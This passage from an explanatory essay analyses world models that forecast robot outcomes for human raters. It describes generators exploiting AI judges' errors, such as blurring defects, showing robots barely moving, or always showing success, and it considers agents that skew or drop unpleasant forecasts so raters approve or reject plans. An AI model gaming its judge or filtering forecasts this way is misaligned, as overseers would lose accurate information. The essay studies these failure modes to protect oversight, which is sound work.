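Data for corrections also takes longer to collect when forecasts are longer. The 4.4 hours of recordings that corrected the humanoid's world model would fill about 2,500 of its six-second episodes. If the storeroom robot needed as many examples of what happens an hour later, one robot would have to work around the clock for more than 100 days, and its policy would change in the meantime.

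## Forecasters trained on ratings of their own forecasts

Real recordings take time to collect, so some groups improve world models using scores of the models' own videos. The world model generates several videos, a judge scores them, and training makes videos like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The judge is usually another AI model, which may have learned from human ratings. A world model trained this way can exploit its judge's errors, just as the policies in the previous cases exploited a world model's errors.

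### Bad videos with good scores

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained generators of robot video on two existing scoring systems. VideoAlign, which learned from human feedback on generated videos, rates visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text prompt from 0 to 1. UnifiedReward-Flex rates alignment with the prompt, physics and style on a scale up to 5. The scores stayed within a narrow range during training, and the videos hardly improved. When the researchers looked through the videos, they found four recurring problems:

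| Problem | Task in the example | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, shadows or objects hide physical defects | Move two cans to opposite sides of a tray | 0.79 of 1 for visual quality |
| The robot barely moves, which avoids mistakes | Grasp a sofa cushion | 2.76 of 5 for alignment |
| The background is simpler than it should be | Move a green block toward a tray | 0.80 of 1 for visual quality |
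| The video seems to follow the prompt but breaks physical laws | Open a tissue box | 3 of 5 for physics |

The team describes these scores as deceptively high, but two of them are middling. The scoring systems also detected some of the problems, giving the video of the cans only 0.35 for agreement with the prompt and the video of the tissue box 1 out of 5 for alignment. The team also doesn't count how often each problem occurred before and after training. The study shows that bad videos can get good scores, but it shows less clearly that training taught the models to make such videos.

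The first problem would be the most serious in a forecast. If a world model learned to blur the moment when the hand touches the cup, raters would see nothing to object to.

### A stricter judge

The proposed fix is to have an AI model, Qwen3.5, judge each video in stages. It checks visual quality first, then whether the video follows the instruction, whether the robot completes the task and whether the physics is plausible. A video must pass each stage before it can earn points at the next, so plausible physics can't make up for an unusable picture. The model votes separately on details, such as whether objects pass through each other, and then reviews its own verdict.

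The researchers developed this judge over more than 20 rounds. In each round, they trained a world model on the current judge's scores, had people check several hundred of the resulting videos, and rewrote the judge's instructions where people disagreed with it. On 100 test videos, the finished judge agreed with people's overall verdict 91% of the time, but with their verdict on physics only 82% of the time. Those videos came from a world model that had not been trained on the judge's scores, so the figures don't show how often the judge would agree with people about videos from one that had.

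In an October 2026 revision, the judge describes each video without knowing the task, then checks the description against requirements fixed in advance. A video that fails an essential requirement earns no reward. In tests on existing videos, undeserved rewards fell from 48 of 60 to none with the AI model Doubao, and from 51 of 60 to 3 with Qwen. AI models supplied the labels, and the researchers had already used the examples during development. Li and colleagues also note that they have not compared the judges in matched training runs, which would show whether a world model can find new ways around the stricter judge.

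The trained world models improved modestly on the robot section of PAI-Bench, a test of generated video of physical tasks. Their scores for reasoning and matching the requested action rose by 0.80, 3.08 and 2.88 points on a 100-point scale. In the June version, Qwen3.5 both supplied the training scores and graded this test, so a world model that had learned to exploit errors in Qwen3.5's grading would also have improved on the test. About 1.35 points of the largest gain came from generating the test videos at a higher resolution.

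### Rewarding success instead of accuracy

Even a judge that never misread a video could make a forecaster worse, because the judge awards points for completing the task and a forecaster also has to show failures. All four prompts that the study prints describe a robot doing what it was asked to do, and training doesn't compare the generated video with the later frames of the real recording. This approach makes sense when the goal is to produce convincing videos of successful robots.

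Suppose a clumsy grasp fails 70% of the time. A world model that always shows it succeeding scores 100% for task completion, while one that shows successes and failures at their true rates scores 30% on average. Training therefore favors the false forecast, and the video can be sharp and physically plausible, with no visual flaw to warn a rater.

### FutureWorlds and RoboImagine

Two recent world models show how recorded observations can replace or supplement a judge. Both start from camera images and a recorded sequence of robot actions, and predict the images that follow. After ordinary training on recordings, each generates four candidate videos for the same actions. Training then makes a candidate more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

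advantage = (candidate's score − average score of the four) / standard deviation of the four scores

These forecasters differ in where their scores come from. *FutureWorlds* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score entirely from the recording, without a judge. It adds the average difference in pixel colors to a perceptual error, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look, and negates the sum. For one of three datasets, it also penalizes errors in the parts of the image that move and in the changes from one frame to the next.

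*Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RoboImagine, which uses the same two errors but gives them only 75% of the weight. The other 25% goes to a judge model with four billion parameters. The judge receives the instruction, the starting image and eight frames from each of two candidates, and picks the candidate that shows more progress on the task. It doesn't receive the recorded outcome or the robot's commands.

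| Training signal | Compares the forecast with a recording? | FutureWorlds | RoboImagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training to predict recorded images | Yes | Used | Used |
| Pixel and perceptual error | Yes | Used | 75% of the later score |
| Errors in moving regions and between frames | Yes | Used for one dataset | Not used |
| Judge's opinion of task progress | No | Not used | 25% of the later score |

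RoboImagine puts both parts of the score on a common scale, then weights closeness to the recording by 0.75 and the judge's preference by 0.25. The judge's preference for one candidate therefore outweighs the other candidate's advantage in closeness when it is more than three times as large. For example, if the robot missed a drawer handle, a video of the miss might be closer to the recording by 0.3 standard deviations, while the judge prefers a video of the drawer opening by 1.5. The recording contributes 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 and the judge 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so training favors the inaccurate video.

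The study compared the two signals on RT-1, a collection of real robot recordings:

| Signal after the initial training | Pixel accuracy in decibels (higher is better) | Perceptual error (lower is better) | Rating by Qwen3-VL (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.37 | 0.173 | 7.04 |
| Judge only | 21.95 | 0.164 | 7.69 |
| Recordings only | 22.67 | 0.151 | 7.97 |
| Both | 22.57 | 0.154 | 8.30 |

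The judge did no obvious damage here. Training on its judgments alone brought the videos closer to the recordings, and training on both its judgments and the recordings reduced accuracy only slightly. But the test may have been too easy to reveal the problem. In the study's main comparison, the real videos get full marks for manipulation success, which suggests that nearly all the recordings show the robot succeeding. A judge that favors progress will then usually favor the accurate forecast, so failed attempts would provide a better test. The higher rating for training on both signals also came from an AI model, using criteria that include success at the task.

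FutureWorlds improved without a judge. After 200 updates, its perceptual error on RT-1 fell from 0.173 to 0.157 in forecasts about three times as long as those it trained on.

However, comparing images can also understate errors that matter to a rater. In a frame of 256 × 320 pixels, a small object might cover 400 pixels, or half a percent of the picture. If the object vanishes and its pixels change by half the color range, the average pixel error rises by about 0.0024. Making the whole picture 1% too bright raises it by 0.01, about four times as much, though a rater would care only about the missing object. FutureWorlds's extra penalty for moving regions helps if the object moves.

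### Keeping ratings away from the forecaster

These cases suggest training the forecaster only on what later happened. Ratings can still train the reward model and, through it, the policy, but they should never change the forecaster. Training then doesn't reward the forecaster for making a plan look good. The argument that a chatbot's words can't influence its simulated outcomes depends on the same separation.

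Ratings can also influence the forecaster indirectly. A company might train ten versions and keep the one whose forecasts raters like best, or remove recordings that raters found unpleasant from the training data. Both choices favor attractive forecasts, even though the training formula doesn't include ratings. The safeguard therefore also has to cover how the company selects versions and data.

How training scores a forecast against the recording also affects which outcomes raters see. Suppose a forecaster gets one point whenever its video ends the way the recording does. For the grasp that fails 70% of the time, a forecaster that always shows failure averages 0.70 points, while one that shows failure in 70% of its videos averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Training would favor the first forecaster, and raters would never see a video in which the grasp succeeds.

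The usual initial training avoids this by scoring the probability p that the forecaster assigns to failure. The average score is

0.7 × log p + 0.3 × log(1 − p)

and it is highest when p is exactly 0.7. The pixel and perceptual errors in FutureWorlds and RoboImagine compare one generated video with one recording, so they probably push toward a single likely outcome. Both systems limit this by penalizing departures from the initially trained model.

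The safeguard also rules out useful corrections from people. A rater who sees a box pass through a wall knows the forecast is wrong, and *RENEW* used judgments of this kind to repair a world model. A compromise would be to let raters flag suspicious forecasts, run those plans, and train the forecaster on the results rather than on the flags. An agent could still exploit any errors that remained in the forecaster.

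### Plans that nobody carries out

People who carry out only the plans they approve never learn how the others would have turned out, like the shop whose chatbot recommended only option B. Suppose the storeroom robot proposes 1,000 plans, 200 of which would block the fire exit. The forecaster is right about 90% of the plans that would block the exit and 90% of those that wouldn't, and raters approve a plan whenever the forecast shows a clear exit.

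| | Exit would stay clear | Exit would be blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and carried out | 720 | 20 |
| Rejected and never carried out | 80 | 180 |

People can check 740 of the forecasts, and 97% of those are right. Only 69% of the other 260 are right, but nobody finds out. The forecaster's record therefore looks better than its true accuracy of 90%, and nobody notices that raters rejected 80 good plans. A system with its own reasons to prevent a plan could forecast a disaster, and if raters then rejected the plan, nobody could show that the forecast was wrong.

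Training the forecaster on the results doesn't solve this, because only 20 of the 740 recordings show a blocked exit. Like the robot world models that learned mostly from successes, the forecaster may become too optimistic about the plans that raters were right to reject.

FutureWorlds can't fill this gap, because its method needs a recording of what the actions led to. Its "alternative futures" are different predictions for a single sequence of actions that a robot carried out, not the results of different plans. A judge like RoboImagine's could score forecasts for plans that nobody ran. People may therefore be tempted to rely on a judge for rejected plans, even though there would be no later recording to reveal its mistakes.

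As in the shop, the direct remedy is to try a few rejected plans, chosen at random. If people ran one in ten, they would find about 8 plans that should have been approved, but they would also cause about 18 blocked exits. That may be acceptable in a storeroom where someone is ready to move the boxes, but not for a plan that could injure someone. For dangerous plans, people could run only the harmless beginning or try a safer version, as with the plastic cups that Rahtz and colleagues suggested. Neither would fully check a forecast of harm that appears only at the end.

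### An agent that chooses what to imagine

In the systems described so far, a program decides which futures the world model generates. An agent that learned throughout its life and directed its own thinking, as people do, might decide this itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023) that such an agent's desires would influence its beliefs even if its world model learned only from prediction errors. He bases this theoretical argument on a model of the human brain and illustrates it with everyday examples rather than experiments on AI.

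The mechanism works as follows:

1. The world model predicts what the senses will report next and adjusts when it is wrong. Desires don't affect this step. Someone who hopes for cash and opens an empty wallet learns that the wallet is empty.
2. A separate system, trained by reward, gives each thought a *valence*, or degree of appeal. A thought with positive valence stays in mind and may lead to action, while a thought with negative valence gives way to another. As Byrnes explains in *Valence & Normativity*, the world model itself can imagine getting up and staying in bed equally well.
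3. To work out how to open a coconut, a person keeps the ending in mind, "and then the coconut will be open", and searches for steps that could lead there. The appeal of the ending makes every thought in the search more appealing, which keeps the search going.
4. When a designer looks for ways a product might fail, the ending is unpleasant, and so is every thought in the search. The designer tends to give up early or never start.
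5. Decisions also determine what the world model learns from. Someone who wants to believe that a political group is violent can look up and read 50 news stories about its violence. The world model then learns from these stories in the normal way.

An agent that drops unappealing futures before it finishes generating them could mislead a rater even if its world model has no errors. Suppose 30 of every 100 futures the world model would generate for a plan end with a blocked exit, and the agent drops 80% of those 30 partway through. That leaves 6 futures with a blocked exit and 70 with a clear one, so the rater sees a blocked exit in about 8% of forecasts instead of 30%. Keeping ratings out of the world model's training wouldn't prevent this, because ratings would still shape what the agent finds appealing.

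Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* gives another explanation of wishful thinking, which is that the brain wrongly applies reward learning to perception and belief. For example, seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a brain that learned this way might learn not to see lions. Such a brain resembles a forecaster trained on ratings, and the safeguard would prevent this kind of learning. Byrnes's mechanism is harder to prevent because it doesn't require reward to change the world model directly.

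Byrnes acknowledges an exception. A parent whose child is late may imagine one disaster after another, although none of these thoughts is appealing. He attributes this to involuntary attention, in which anxiety keeps forcing the subject back into mind. One commenter on the post thought this was the norm, not an exception, because brains evolved mainly to prevent bad outcomes. If so, some brain-like agents might be too pessimistic.

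Experiencing the consequences of a false belief can also correct the bias. Byrnes notes that people rarely fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. He expects more wishful thinking where false beliefs have no immediate consequences for the person who holds them, as in politics. By the same reasoning, an agent's forecasts for rejected plans would be especially prone to wishful thinking, because the agent never experiences the results.

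Byrnes thinks the problem is hard to avoid in a very capable AI. His mechanism applies to an AI that can direct its own thinking and choose what to learn, and he doubts that an AI without this ability could do innovative science. In 2023 he gave GPT-4 as an example of an AI without it. Language models have since learned through reinforcement to direct long chains of reasoning, so his mechanism may apply to newer ones. He also thinks the bias may not matter much, because a smart enough AI would see that accurate beliefs are useful and learn habits that correct for it. However, an agent that wants accurate beliefs for its own decisions may not want to show a rater an accurate forecast.

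In the comments on *Valence & Beliefs*, Charlie Steiner doubted that the bias is fundamental. He suggested that an AI might be able to evaluate thoughts differently depending on the task, so that imagining a failure would not be unpleasant while it was looking for failures. Byrnes replied, with low confidence, that this probably wouldn't work, because planning and looking for problems may be too intertwined to separate, and an agent has to weigh time spent on one against the other. He thought any version that did work would be much the same as learned habits.

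Carl Shulman suggested rewarding an AI for doing well in forecasting tournaments, which score predictions against what happens. Byrnes liked the idea but would not make this reward the agent's only motivation. Tournaments would give the agent a reason to imagine unpleasant futures, though only for questions that someone eventually answers.

A program could also produce the forecasts shown to raters by drawing futures at random from the agent's world model, so that the agent couldn't leave out the unpleasant ones. But the agent would still choose the experiences its world model learned from. If the storeroom robot never went back to look at the fire exit, its world model would have little data on whether boxes were blocking it.
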